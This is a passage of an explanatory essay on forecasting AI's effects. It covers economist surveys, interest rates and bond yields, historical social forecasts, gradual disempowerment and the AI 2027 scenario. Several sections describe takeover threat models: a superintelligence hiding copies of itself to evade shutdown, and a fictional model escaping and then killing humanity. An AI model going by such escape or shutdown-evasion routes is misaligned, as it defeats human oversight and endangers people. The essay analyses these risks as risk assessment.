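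Jones's rough 2025 calculation shows why small probabilities have such large effects. American agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that price, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American output per head. For someone who thinks the risk is one in a million, removing it is worth $10.

These models are useful to anyone who already has a probability of extinction in mind, and they show that even an unlikely risk can justify expensive precautions. But citing them as evidence that AI will cause extinction would be circular, because the economists assumed that risk when they built the models. Nordhaus's model leaves out extinction, so his finding that explosive growth is distant is not evidence that AI is safe.

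## What do economists and financial markets expect from AI?

Economic models can produce anything from ordinary to explosive growth, but they don't show which outcome people expect. Surveys provide direct evidence of what economists expect. The prices investors pay for bonds and shares also reveal something about their expectations.

### The 2026 survey

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took about eight hours to complete, and only about 3% of the invited experts finished it. Just two of the 69 economists came from a list of famous economists that included Nobel prize-winners.

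Participants considered the same slow, moderate and rapid scenarios as the LEAP panel for AI's abilities by the end of 2030. The rapid scenario includes AI that matches a very good chief executive at running companies, and robots that can fix the plumbing in any home. These systems must also be as reliable as human professionals and cost no more. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%. The other groups' averages for rapid progress were between 13% and 18%.

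The table shows the median forecasts of yearly American growth from 2045 to 2050 and of labour force participation in 2050. Labour force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| Group | Growth, overall | Growth after rapid progress (80% range) | Participation, overall | Participation after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) | 58.3% | 55.0% |
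| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists' overall growth forecast of 2.5% is close to recent growth, but two official long-range projections for the same period are 1.3% and 1.6%. In the rapid case, the economists expected the economy to be 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast. They also expected AI to reduce the labour force by about 10 million people, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71%.

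These would be big changes, but each has a precedent. The American economy grew by about 4% a year on average from 1951 to 1973, for example, and labour force participation was below 60% before women entered paid work in large numbers. No group's median forecast was close to the 20% growth that Nordhaus used to define an economic singularity.

### Is the rapid case underrated?

Critics can argue that 14% is too low a chance of rapid progress or that 3.5% is too low a forecast of the growth that would follow. Economists on the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026 and gave rapid progress a median chance of 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey. The difference may reflect recent news about AI or a different group of economists. Forecasters have a record of underestimating AI in mathematics, which is another reason to raise the probability. But the rapid scenario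 also requires extremely capable robots, and success in mathematics is weak evidence about when those will arrive.

Expected growth depends more on how fast the economy would grow under rapid AI progress than on how likely that progress is. With the economists' figures, doubling the chance of rapid progress to 28% would raise expected growth in the late 2040s by only about 0.15 percentage points. In a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. If rapid progress led to growth like that, doubling its probability would raise expected growth by about 1.8 points.

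Their scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing that AI is powerful. The scenario also assumes that AI is already doing the work, whereas the survey's scenarios describe only what AI could do. Much of the gap between 3.5% and 15% therefore depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, the economists expected modest growth because of slow adoption, ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Some also pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. These are good reasons to expect little change by 2030, but they are weaker for the late 2040s, when businesses would have had 15 years to adopt the technology and robots could have built many of the factories needed. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants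 may have relied too heavily on the historical charts that the survey displayed prominently. If the rapid scenario happened as written, growth would probably exceed 3.5%, although electrification shows that delays of several decades can happen.

The economists surveyed also disagreed more about what powerful AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. Differences between scenarios accounted for only about 5% of the variance in their growth forecasts. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) highlights this result and calls the survey the best set of estimates available. But the percentage is low partly because the economists expected similar growth in every scenario. The researchers also capped growth at 10% in the calculation to stop a few extreme answers from dominating it, so the result could not fully reflect the views of anyone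 who expects explosive growth.

### What the survey did not ask

The survey covered growth, jobs, inequality and policy, but not the probability of a catastrophe. In its question about AI's impact on society by 2050, the most dramatic option was a change at least as great as the Industrial Revolution.

Participants could enter growth of −100% if they thought that "human economic activity ceases". However, the survey asked only for a middle estimate, a low value that growth had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. Someone who saw a 5% chance of extinction would have had no reason to enter −100% for any of these. If a few people did enter it, their answers would not show up in the group's median.

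The economists' low estimate for the rapid case was 1% growth, so the typical economist put the chance of economic activity ending completely below 10%. That is compatible with the superforecasters' 0.38% risk of extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament and with the specialists' 3%. Some economists mentioned existential risk, war or social collapse in their written explanations. The survey can't measure the risk of a permanent loss of control, because the economy could grow quickly while people lost their influence over it.

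### Interest rates as a forecast

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish propose using interest rates to find out what investors expect. People who think they will soon be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who think they will soon be dead. In both cases borrowers have to offer a higher return to attract savings. The real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, should therefore rise if investors expect AI to cause either explosive growth or extinction. The standard formula is:

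r = ρ + δ + θg

In this equation, *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and *g* is expected growth in consumption. θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. The table uses ρ = 1% and θ = 1.

| What investors expect | Impatience (ρ) | Chance of extinction (δ) | Effect of growth (θg) | Real interest rate (r) |
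|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth of 2% | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| AI raises growth to 5% | 1% | 0% | 5% | 6% |
| Growth of 2%, with a 3% yearly risk of extinction | 1% | 3% | 2% | 6% |
| Explosive growth of 30% | 1% | 0% | 30% | 31% |

A rate of 6% could thus be very good or very bad news. A low rate is more informative because it counts against both. When Chow and colleagues first published the argument in early 2023, 30- to 50-year real rates were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

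The theory depends on a link between growth and interest rates, but the evidence for that link is mixed. Chow and colleagues found that in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, high real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But these data cover only a few decades, so the 10- to 20-year periods overlap heavily. Other researchers, often using shorter-term rates, have found a weak or negative relationship.

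Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can mean more of today's goods or entirely new ones. Someone who expects AI to produce a treatment for ageing, for example, has a strong reason to save for it. Uncertainty can also push rates down, because people who are unsure about their future income save more as a precaution.

### How much belief would show up?

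Few investors are certain about AI, and a small probability of an extreme outcome has only a small effect on interest rates. Suppose there is a 10% chance that, within 30 years, AI will either kill everyone or make everyone so rich that money no longer matters. A bond that pays out in 30 years would be worthless to its owner in either case, so its price should fall by 10%. That raises its annual yield by only about 0.35 percentage points.

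The published extinction estimates would affect interest rates even less. If the risk is the same every year until 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% would add 0.005 percentage points to rates and the specialists' 3% would add 0.04. A 25% risk, the worried group's starting estimate in the 2023 debate, would add 0.4 points, and a 99% risk would add more than 6. Interest rates can therefore provide evidence against near-certain extinction, but they can't resolve the disagreement between most forecasters.

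Real rates have risen considerably since Chow and colleagues made their argument. The American government sells Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), bonds whose payments rise with prices, so their yields directly measure real rates. In early 2023, 30-year TIPS yielded roughly 1.5%. Kotok's *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026) reports a yield of 3.02% on 20 August 2026, the highest in 25 years, and about 2.95% on 24 September. The 10-year yield was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), and 2.95% four days later, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026).

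These rates are far below the 31% in the table, so investors as a group don't expect explosive growth soon, though the rates are consistent with a smaller chance of it. If AI caused the whole rise of about 1.5 percentage points in 30-year yields, the rise would imply a 36% chance of extinction or extreme abundance within 30 years, but the chance could be close to zero if AI caused none of it.

Many other forces move interest rates, including government borrowing, central banks and demand for investment. The yield on ordinary 30-year government bonds rose from 4.63% in late February 2026 to 5.66% on 5 October, then fell to 5.30% by 23 November (Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%*, 2026). Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) shows that most of the rise in 10-year yields between February and September was in real rates, so higher expected inflation does not explain most of it. Several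 other causes remain possible. For example, heavy borrowing to build data centres could raise rates even if the investment turned out to be a waste.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) describes another possible cause of higher interest rates. In this model, people race to build up wealth before AI arrives because their wealth will determine how much they gain from it. The race can push rates up long before any breakthrough, even if nobody fears extinction.

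### Bond yields when new models appear

One way to separate the effect of AI from other influences is to look at how markets react to AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied American bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell on average, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth or fear extinction.

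Andrews and Farboodi classified a release as good news if forecasters on Metaculus moved their date for general AI closer around the same time, and as bad news if they moved it further away. Yields fell significantly only around the good-news releases. This result did not depend on any two or three releases. The 2025 version of the study, which covered only 17 releases, also found that yields fell.

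In the simplest version of the theory, an average release lowered expected growth in consumption by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 percentage points. (The second figure is twice the first because Andrews and Farboodi set θ at 2.) It would be strange if faster progress in AI made investors expect slower growth. They might have found the new models safer or less impressive than they expected, but there are also explanations unrelated to either.

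Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that yields can fall without investors lowering their expectations of growth. If AI succeeds, the government will collect more tax and its bonds will be safer, so investors will accept a lower return on them. AI might also enrich wealthy people who save most of their gains, which would increase demand for safe bonds. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. A follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download, which makes the pattern harder to explain.

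The bond study is good evidence that investors think AI matters for the whole economy. It provides no sign that new models have made them more afraid of extinction, but a modest increase in fear would change yields too little to detect. If investors raised their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 from 3% to 4%, yields would rise by only about 0.014 percentage points, a small fraction of the falls that Andrews and Farboodi measured.

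### Betting on the end of the world

A common objection to the interest-rate test is that traders can't profit from being right about extinction. Normally, if bond prices are too high, well-informed traders bet against them until they fall. A trader who foresees extinction can collect on such a bet only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the money. If real yields rose from 3% to 4%, for example, a bond with a single payment in 30 years would lose about a quarter of its price, and the trader would make a large profit. But if the danger arrived without warning, the trader would have paid the costs of the bet for years and gained nothing.

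Chow and colleagues' argument depends only partly on traders. Someone who expects to die soon can save less and spend the money now, and if enough people did this, interest rates would rise. But few people can borrow large sums to spend on themselves, and the very rich can already buy almost anything they want. Pension funds and insurers hold long-term bonds to match payments they have promised to make decades from now, whatever their managers think about AI.

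The objection therefore makes low interest rates weaker evidence against extinction, especially sudden extinction. It applies less to using rates as evidence about growth, because traders who correctly predict a boom will be alive to profit from it. The objection gives no reason to think extinction is likely, since rates would also be low if investors were right to ignore the risk.

### Why falling AI shares prove little

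AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost another 2.6% on 4 December, the last trading day before Lange wrote. AI could raise or lower share prices, which depend on profits as well as interest rates, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that investors have stopped believing in transformative AI.

A simple formula for the price of a share is next year's dividend divided by the difference between the return investors require and the growth rate of dividends. If they require 5% and dividends grow by 2% a year, the share is worth about 33 times next year's dividend. If a rise in interest rates increases the required return to 6%, the share is worth 25 times that dividend, so its price falls by a quarter even though investors' expectations of AI have not changed.

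Good news about growth can have the same effect. Suppose investors expect AI to raise the growth of both consumption and dividends by one percentage point. With θ at 2, interest rates rise by two points, so the required return becomes 7% and dividend growth 3%. The share is again worth 25 times its dividend. With θ at 1, its price would not change. This is one reason Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates to share prices. The other is that fear of extinction would lower share prices, while hope of a boom might raise them.

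The share prices of AI companies are an even less reliable guide than the market as a whole. Competition could make AI so cheap that its developers earn little from it, even if it transforms the economy. New regulations or doubts about how companies will pay for data centres could also lower share prices without changing what AI will eventually be able to do.

Andrews and Farboodi describe a way to rule out extinction as the cause of some price changes. Suppose two bonds pay out in 2056, and one costs $40 and the other $30. If investors suddenly see an extra 10% chance that nobody will be alive to receive the money, the prices fall to $36 and $27, and the first bond still costs a third more than the second. Fear of extinction alone cannot change that ratio, so if the ratio changes, investors must have revised their beliefs about a world in which people survive.

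## How well have social arguments about rivalry, power and collapse predicted events?

Over the past sixty years, people have used social arguments to forecast the spread of nuclear weapons, the ruin of shared resources and unrest in the United States, and to explain the politics of countries that depend on oil revenue. This record bears on claims that bond yields and growth figures can't test, including claims about whether rivals will restrain themselves or whether governments will go on serving people they no longer need.

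### Rivalry and the bomb

The argument that AI developers will race assumes that when a technology gives its owner power over rivals, everyone who can build it will. Around 1960 many experts believed this about nuclear weapons. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country able to make them had so far "resisted the temptation". *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) quotes this remark as typical of the pessimists. Canada was arguably already a counterexample. The British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox judged in 1962 that it had been able to build a bomb since 1957 and had chosen not to.

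President John F. Kennedy gave the best-known forecast on 21 March 1963, when a reporter asked whether he still hoped for a treaty to ban nuclear tests. He said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975, "unless we are successful" (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He also saw a possibility that a president in the 1970s would face 15, 20 or 25. These were totals, but later writers often report them as numbers of new nuclear states. For example, The National Interest's *The End of Nuclear Proliferation?* says Kennedy predicted 10 to 20 new ones by 1975.

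The number of countries with nuclear weapons has never reached the ten that Kennedy feared for 1970. At most seven had them by 1975, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb, and India, which described its 1974 test as peaceful. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine today.

His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a more careful forecast a month earlier. It named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years and rated how much each wanted them.

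| Country | Motivation, as McNamara rated it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| China | High | Tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Israel | Moderate to high | Probably had one by the late 1960s |
| West Germany | Moderate | Did not build one |
| India | Low or unclear | Tested a device in 1974 |
| South Africa | Low or unclear | Built six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990 |
| Sweden | Low or unclear | Gave up its weapons research |
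| Japan | Low or unclear | Did not build one |
| Australia | Low or unclear | Did not build one |

Only China and Israel built a bomb within the forecast's ten years. McNamara had rated both among the most eager, though he rated Egypt as eager as Israel and Egypt never built one. His ratings still support Yusuf's main explanation for the failed forecasts, that experts focused on whether countries could build a bomb and paid too little attention to whether they wanted one. The nuclear specialists whose forecasts Tetlock scored decades later did well partly because they considered both.

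Governments also worked hard to change what countries wanted. Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, credit treaties, American promises to defend allies, and penalties such as sanctions with helping to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, describes the "extraordinary lengths" to which the United States went to slow, halt and reverse that spread. This effort partly excuses Kennedy, who forecast what would happen if it failed, but not the general claim that rivalry leaves capable states no choice. Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts have had a biased view of nuclear history since the 1960s because they treat it as a story of proliferation and largely leave out countries that gave up the bomb.

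AI developers may be harder to restrain than governments seeking nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon earns no money, and a superpower could offer an ally protection in place of one, but nobody can offer a company a comparable substitute for the profits of a leading AI system. The barriers to nuclear proliferation may not last. Brewer and colleagues think several are weakening as allies lose trust in the United States, and the German broadcaster DW reported in 2026 that more governments were again relying on nuclear weapons for their defence.

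Rivalry between the two leading nuclear powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, worked much as the pessimists expected. They built tens of thousands of warheads, and fear of the other side's progress drove them on even when the fear was mistaken. In 1957 American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. Yusuf notes that such exaggerations gave American officials a reason to build far more weapons than deterrence required. American officials had also underestimated Soviet progress. Five days before the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, a report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. AI companies and governments that guess at each other's secret progress could make both mistakes.

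### Which commons survive?

Racing is an example of a wider problem in which each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its usual name in "The Tragedy of the Commons", published in *Science* in 1968. He imagined herders who share a pasture. Suppose there are ten of them, and an extra cow earns its owner $100 but does $150 of damage to the grass, which all ten share equally. The owner bears only $15 of the damage and so gains $85. If all ten add a cow, each earns $100 but bears $150 of damage, and ends up $50 poorer. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all" unless people divide the resource into private property or agree to coerce one another.

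His main concern was population growth. He thought appeals to conscience would fail because people who ignored them would have more children, so society would have to take away the freedom to choose how many children to have. Birth rates have since fallen in most of the world. China and, for a time, India used coercion, but most countries did not. The pasture was a poor model for families because parents bear much of the cost of raising each child.

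Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, studied real pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Villagers could easily count each other's cows, and an official fined anyone who broke the rule. The pasture was still in use more than four centuries later. Other commons failed, including several fisheries on the Turkish coast where no one could keep out a steady stream of newcomers with bigger boats.

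Ostrom drew from such cases a set of conditions that lasting commons tended to share. It was clear who could use the resource, the users helped make the rules and watched each other, penalties started small, disputes were easy to settle, and the government let the users organise. In 2010 Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies and found the conditions well supported. Hardin later said he should have written about the "unmanaged" commons.

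With that word added, his prediction does quite well. Ocean fish are hard to count, and boats from many countries can chase them. The share of fish stocks that the United Nations classes as overfished has risen from 10% in 1974 to more than a third. Management can also fail. Canada controlled the cod fishery off Newfoundland for years before it collapsed. The government closed the fishery in 1992 and did not reopen it to commercial fishing until 2024.

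AI meets some of Ostrom's conditions better than ocean fishing does. Only a few companies can build the most advanced systems, and governments found it easier to agree on protecting the ozone layer because few companies made the chemicals that damaged it. But AI companies can't easily see how carefully their rivals work, and no authority has the power to fine all of them. Ostrom's villagers could also learn from their mistakes. After a bad summer in Törbel, they had lost some grass and knew which rule to change, but nobody could correct the rules for AI after it had ended civilisation.

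### A forecast of American unrest

Peter Turchin, a former ecologist who applies mathematics to history, made an unusually bold social forecast. In a letter to *Nature* in 2010, he predicted that the United States and western Europe would probably become less stable over the following ten years. He based it on a theory by the sociologist Jack Goldstone, who had found similar pressures building up before the English Civil War and the French Revolution. The model multiplies three of them:

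political stress = mass discontent × competition within the elite × weakness of the state

In the model, mass discontent rises when wages fall behind output per head, more people live in cities, and more of the population is in its twenties. Elite competition rises when there are more rich and highly educated people for each government post, and when their incomes fall relative to output per head. State weakness is measured as government debt as a share of the economy, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. Because the model multiplies these three pressures together, a 25% rise in each almost doubles the total.

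Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, tested the prediction against an international archive of political events. In both the United States and Britain, the yearly numbers of riots and anti-government demonstrations increased about tenfold after 2010. The data ended in 2018, so the increase was not caused by the pandemic or the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. Unrest had been declining for decades before 2010, so extending that trend would have produced a wrong forecast. In a 2011 book, the psychologist Steven Pinker had argued that violence was in long-term decline.

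The forecast got the direction right, but it is weak evidence for the model. Turchin did not specify how much unrest would count as success, did not publish the details of the model until 2013, and helped score the forecast himself. He and Korotayev used riots and demonstrations because more serious events, such as revolutions, are too rare in Western democracies to analyse. In the United States after 2010, peaceful demonstrations were about five times as common as riots.

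Simpler explanations would have led to the same forecast. Turchin noted in his letter that American unrest had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and adding fifty years to the last peak gives 2020 without any data on wages or elites. Unrest also rose after 2010 in France, Italy and Spain, for which nobody had built a full model. Turchin and Korotayev treat the similarity as interesting support, but a shared shock such as the 2008 financial crisis could also explain it.

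The historical evidence for the theory has a similar weakness, because nearly all of the twenty or so episodes that Turchin and Korotayev cite are crises (Britain in the 1840s, which avoided revolution, is an exception). They show that pressure came before breakdowns, but not how often pressure passed without one. Reviewing Turchin's 2023 book *End Times* in Compact, Christian Parenti complains of "conceptual vagueness", which makes it harder to tell when a country has too many would-be members of the elite. Few outsiders have tried to settle such questions, and Scheidel (2026) finds in *Toward a New Universal History?* that academic historians remain disengaged from this kind of work.

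The theory implies unrest far more severe than demonstrations. Turchin and Korotayev write that in every case studied in detail, peaceful periods have given way to violence, state breakdown and recurrent civil war. After they wrote this, a mob attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, but by December 2026 the country had not had a civil war or government collapse.

### When institutions no longer need people

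Turchin's model assumes that discontented people can threaten a state, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* concerns a future in which they no longer can. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, buying and protesting, and partly because these institutions can't work without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who treats people badly enough loses output and revenue, and perhaps the obedience of the army.

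AI then becomes cheaper or better than people at this work. A firm that replaces its staff gains on its competitors, so managers who would rather keep people come under pressure to do the same. As wages shrink, governments draw more of their revenue from AI businesses and less from workers. Machines take over administration, policing and defence, and people increasingly rely on AI for news, entertainment and company, all without requiring a sudden leap in technology.

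People might still reverse the loss of influence described so far. In this scenario it becomes permanent because the institutions that could correct each other weaken together. Voters can normally regulate companies, for example, but here companies use the wealth from AI to influence politics, and governments protect the industry that funds them. By the time most people want to change course, strikes, tax revolts and mutinies no longer work. In the worst case people lose the land and energy they need to live, because machines can use both more profitably.

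*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simpler route, in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford to survive. Governments could prevent the second step by paying everyone an income. In the fuller argument, payments would only postpone the problem, since people would then depend on a government that had no need to keep paying.

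### The evidence from oil states

Countries that depend on oil revenue are the closest existing test, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing most people's work. In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross analysed 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income and region. He suggested that this was because oil governments can keep taxes low and buy support, they can afford strong security forces, and their people are slower to move into work that helps them organise.

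Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. Ross had mainly compared countries with each other, so something else about the oil states, such as weak institutions that predated the oil, might explain the difference. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, and asked whether they became less democratic as their oil and mineral income grew. The countries generally did not, and some became more democratic.

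Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in 2014 and found that oil's effect on democracy depended on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised their oil industries, and from about 1980 oil-rich autocracies were less likely to become democracies. This plausibly reconciles the conflicting results, but Andersen and Ross looked for the change after seeing Haber and Menaldo's result, and their finding rests on only a few decades.

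If they are right, the outcome depends on who receives the money. AI profits now go mainly to private companies, as oil profits once did, so governments still need taxes from other people. The evidence is also more about autocracies that stayed autocratic than democracies that failed. Norway stayed a democracy after finding oil, which is encouraging for countries that are already democracies when AI arrives.

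Oil states also differ from the AI scenario because they still need people. In late 1978 striking oil workers cut Iran's production by more than two-thirds. The shah left the country in January 1979, and his government collapsed in February, when the army declared itself neutral. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's rulers promised their people about $130 billion in housing, jobs and benefits. Oil had made these governments less dependent on their people, but the shah still needed workers and soldiers, and the Saudi royal family evidently still feared a revolt. The evidence supports the first part of the argument, that rulers become less accountable as they need people less. It can't show what happens when they need nobody, because no government has been in that position.

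### Objections to gradual disempowerment

People who own AI systems could stay in charge of them. If the systems do what their owners ask, shareholders can order them to protect human interests, and citizens can use AI advisers to see a threat coming. Kulveit and colleagues expect owners who let slower human judgement interfere to lose out to competitors. Property rights also protect people only while the state enforces them. These objections are convincing about most people, who own little, but less so about the few who would own a great deal. If those few ran the world, it would be bad for everyone else, but humans would still be in control.

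Pensioners are a good counterexample to the idea that states look after only those they need. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend more on them than on almost any other group. A defender of the idea can reply, correctly, that pensioners vote, have working relatives, and live among workers who expect to retire. But this shows that the link between usefulness and good treatment depends on institutions, which can outlast the conditions that created them. Nobody knows how long those institutions would last if no voter did useful work.

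*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption, which it finds in several gradual scenarios, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment might bring strikes, riots or new governments long before machines could replace the police, and any of these might halt the investment that AI depends on. In Turchin's theory, falling wages and a surplus of frustrated graduates make a state unstable. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that unrest might drive governments to automate their security forces sooner. Either way, a struggle seems more likely than a smooth decline that nobody resists, and anyone proposing such a scenario has to explain why people would lose that struggle.

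### Would there be time to step in?

Some sceptics accept that dangerous AI is possible but think people would have many chances to stop it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. People could decide not to build a superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at almost everything), as Pinker recommends. They could also keep control of the energy and chips it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, keep the AI away from weapons, or switch it off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and switch the AI off, but by 2023 he was warning of existential risks himself.

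Swoboda and colleagues give little weight to checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. It could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to shut it down. Deciding not to build one is a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognise the danger and cooperate. New AI abilities are hard to predict, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risks. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, no leading laboratory joined.

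Much of the first objection follows from its definition of superintelligence. A machine that outthinks people at everything, including persuasion and planning, will by assumption find a way round most obstacles. But developers would probably build weaker systems first, and these might misbehave while people could still contain them. The failed pause is also limited evidence, because few people in 2023 thought that the models of the day could cause a catastrophe. The United States did take the spread of nuclear weapons seriously, and in the 1970s and 1980s it successfully pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their nuclear weapons programmes.

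Having several checkpoints helps less if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of five checkpoints has a 50% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail is about 3%. Now suppose there is a 25% chance of intense competition, and that each checkpoint works 5% of the time under intense competition and 65% of the time otherwise. Each checkpoint still has a 50% chance of working overall, but the chance that all five fail is now about 20%.

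The argument works even less well against gradual disempowerment. There may be thousands of chances to step in, including elections and decisions to automate an office, but none of them looks like the moment to stop. People's power to act also shrinks as the process goes on, so they may achieve more by acting early, even when it seems unnecessary, than by waiting for a chance that everybody recognises.

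### From direction to permanence

Social arguments have predicted the direction of events better than their extent. As predicted, rivalry produced an arms race between the superpowers, fishing fleets depleted seas that nobody controlled, and American unrest grew. Oil probably helped autocrats stay in power after 1980. The forecasts did badly when they assumed that everyone would give in to a pressure, as in Kennedy's forecast of 15 or 20 nuclear powers, or that people would not make rules to resist it, as in Hardin's account of herders sharing a pasture.

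In none of these cases was an irreversible end correctly predicted. South Africa dismantled its bombs, American unrest subsided after each of its earlier peaks, and the shah fell despite his oil. Even the Newfoundland cod have partly recovered, after more than thirty years. Sceptics can fairly take this as a reason to expect people to recover from most of what AI does to their institutions.

But each reversal depended on people who could still influence events. South Africa's white rulers chose to give up their nuclear weapons, Iranian workers could stop the oil, and the shah's soldiers could stop defending his government. *Gradual Disempowerment* is the only one of these arguments that gives a reason why such reversals would stop, which is that machines would replace both the workers and the soldiers. No oil state has done this, so their record can't show whether it would prevent reversals.

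## How are the dated AI scenarios doing so far?

Most end-of-civilisation scenarios for AI have no dates, so nobody can check whether events are on schedule. The main exception is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with four co-authors on 3 April 2025. It describes the following few years almost month by month and gives figures for test scores, revenue and computing power.

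### From coding agents to catastrophe

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that trains its AI mainly to speed up AI research. In 2025 its agents are impressive but unreliable. In early 2026 they automate much of the company's coding. By mid-2026 China has pooled its companies' efforts to catch up. In early 2027 OpenBrain finds that its Agent-2 model could probably escape and copy itself, and by March its AI systems outperform its best programmers. Those systems build better ones, and by the end of 2027 the company has a superintelligence.

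One of the later models has goals of its own, and the company's safety team finds evidence of this in autumn 2027. The scenario then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, managers and officials continue because they fear losing to China, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, they return to a model whose reasoning they can read, and humanity survives. The catastrophe therefore depends on rivalry and automated research as well as on a technical claim about the AI's goals.

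When AI 2027 was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

### The authors' own grades

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared 15 numerical predictions with what had happened. They calculated progress on each as a percentage of the predicted pace and, after averaging by category, got 58–66%. At 65%, the 33 months between AI 2027's publication and the end of 2027 would stretch to 51, which would move superintelligence to mid-2029.

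The result depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo sensibly preferred the lower figures, even though these made their own scenario look worse, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which matters less than what AI can do with it.

They also found an error in a graph published with the scenario. The graph showed how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR. Real progress was 104% of the pace in a central run of their original model, but only 66% of the pace on the mistaken graph.

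The overall figure had risen to about 75% by July 2026, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%. Progress had sped up, but the two gradings are not strictly comparable because the August one left out some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where the scenario had done badly.

### Other people's checks

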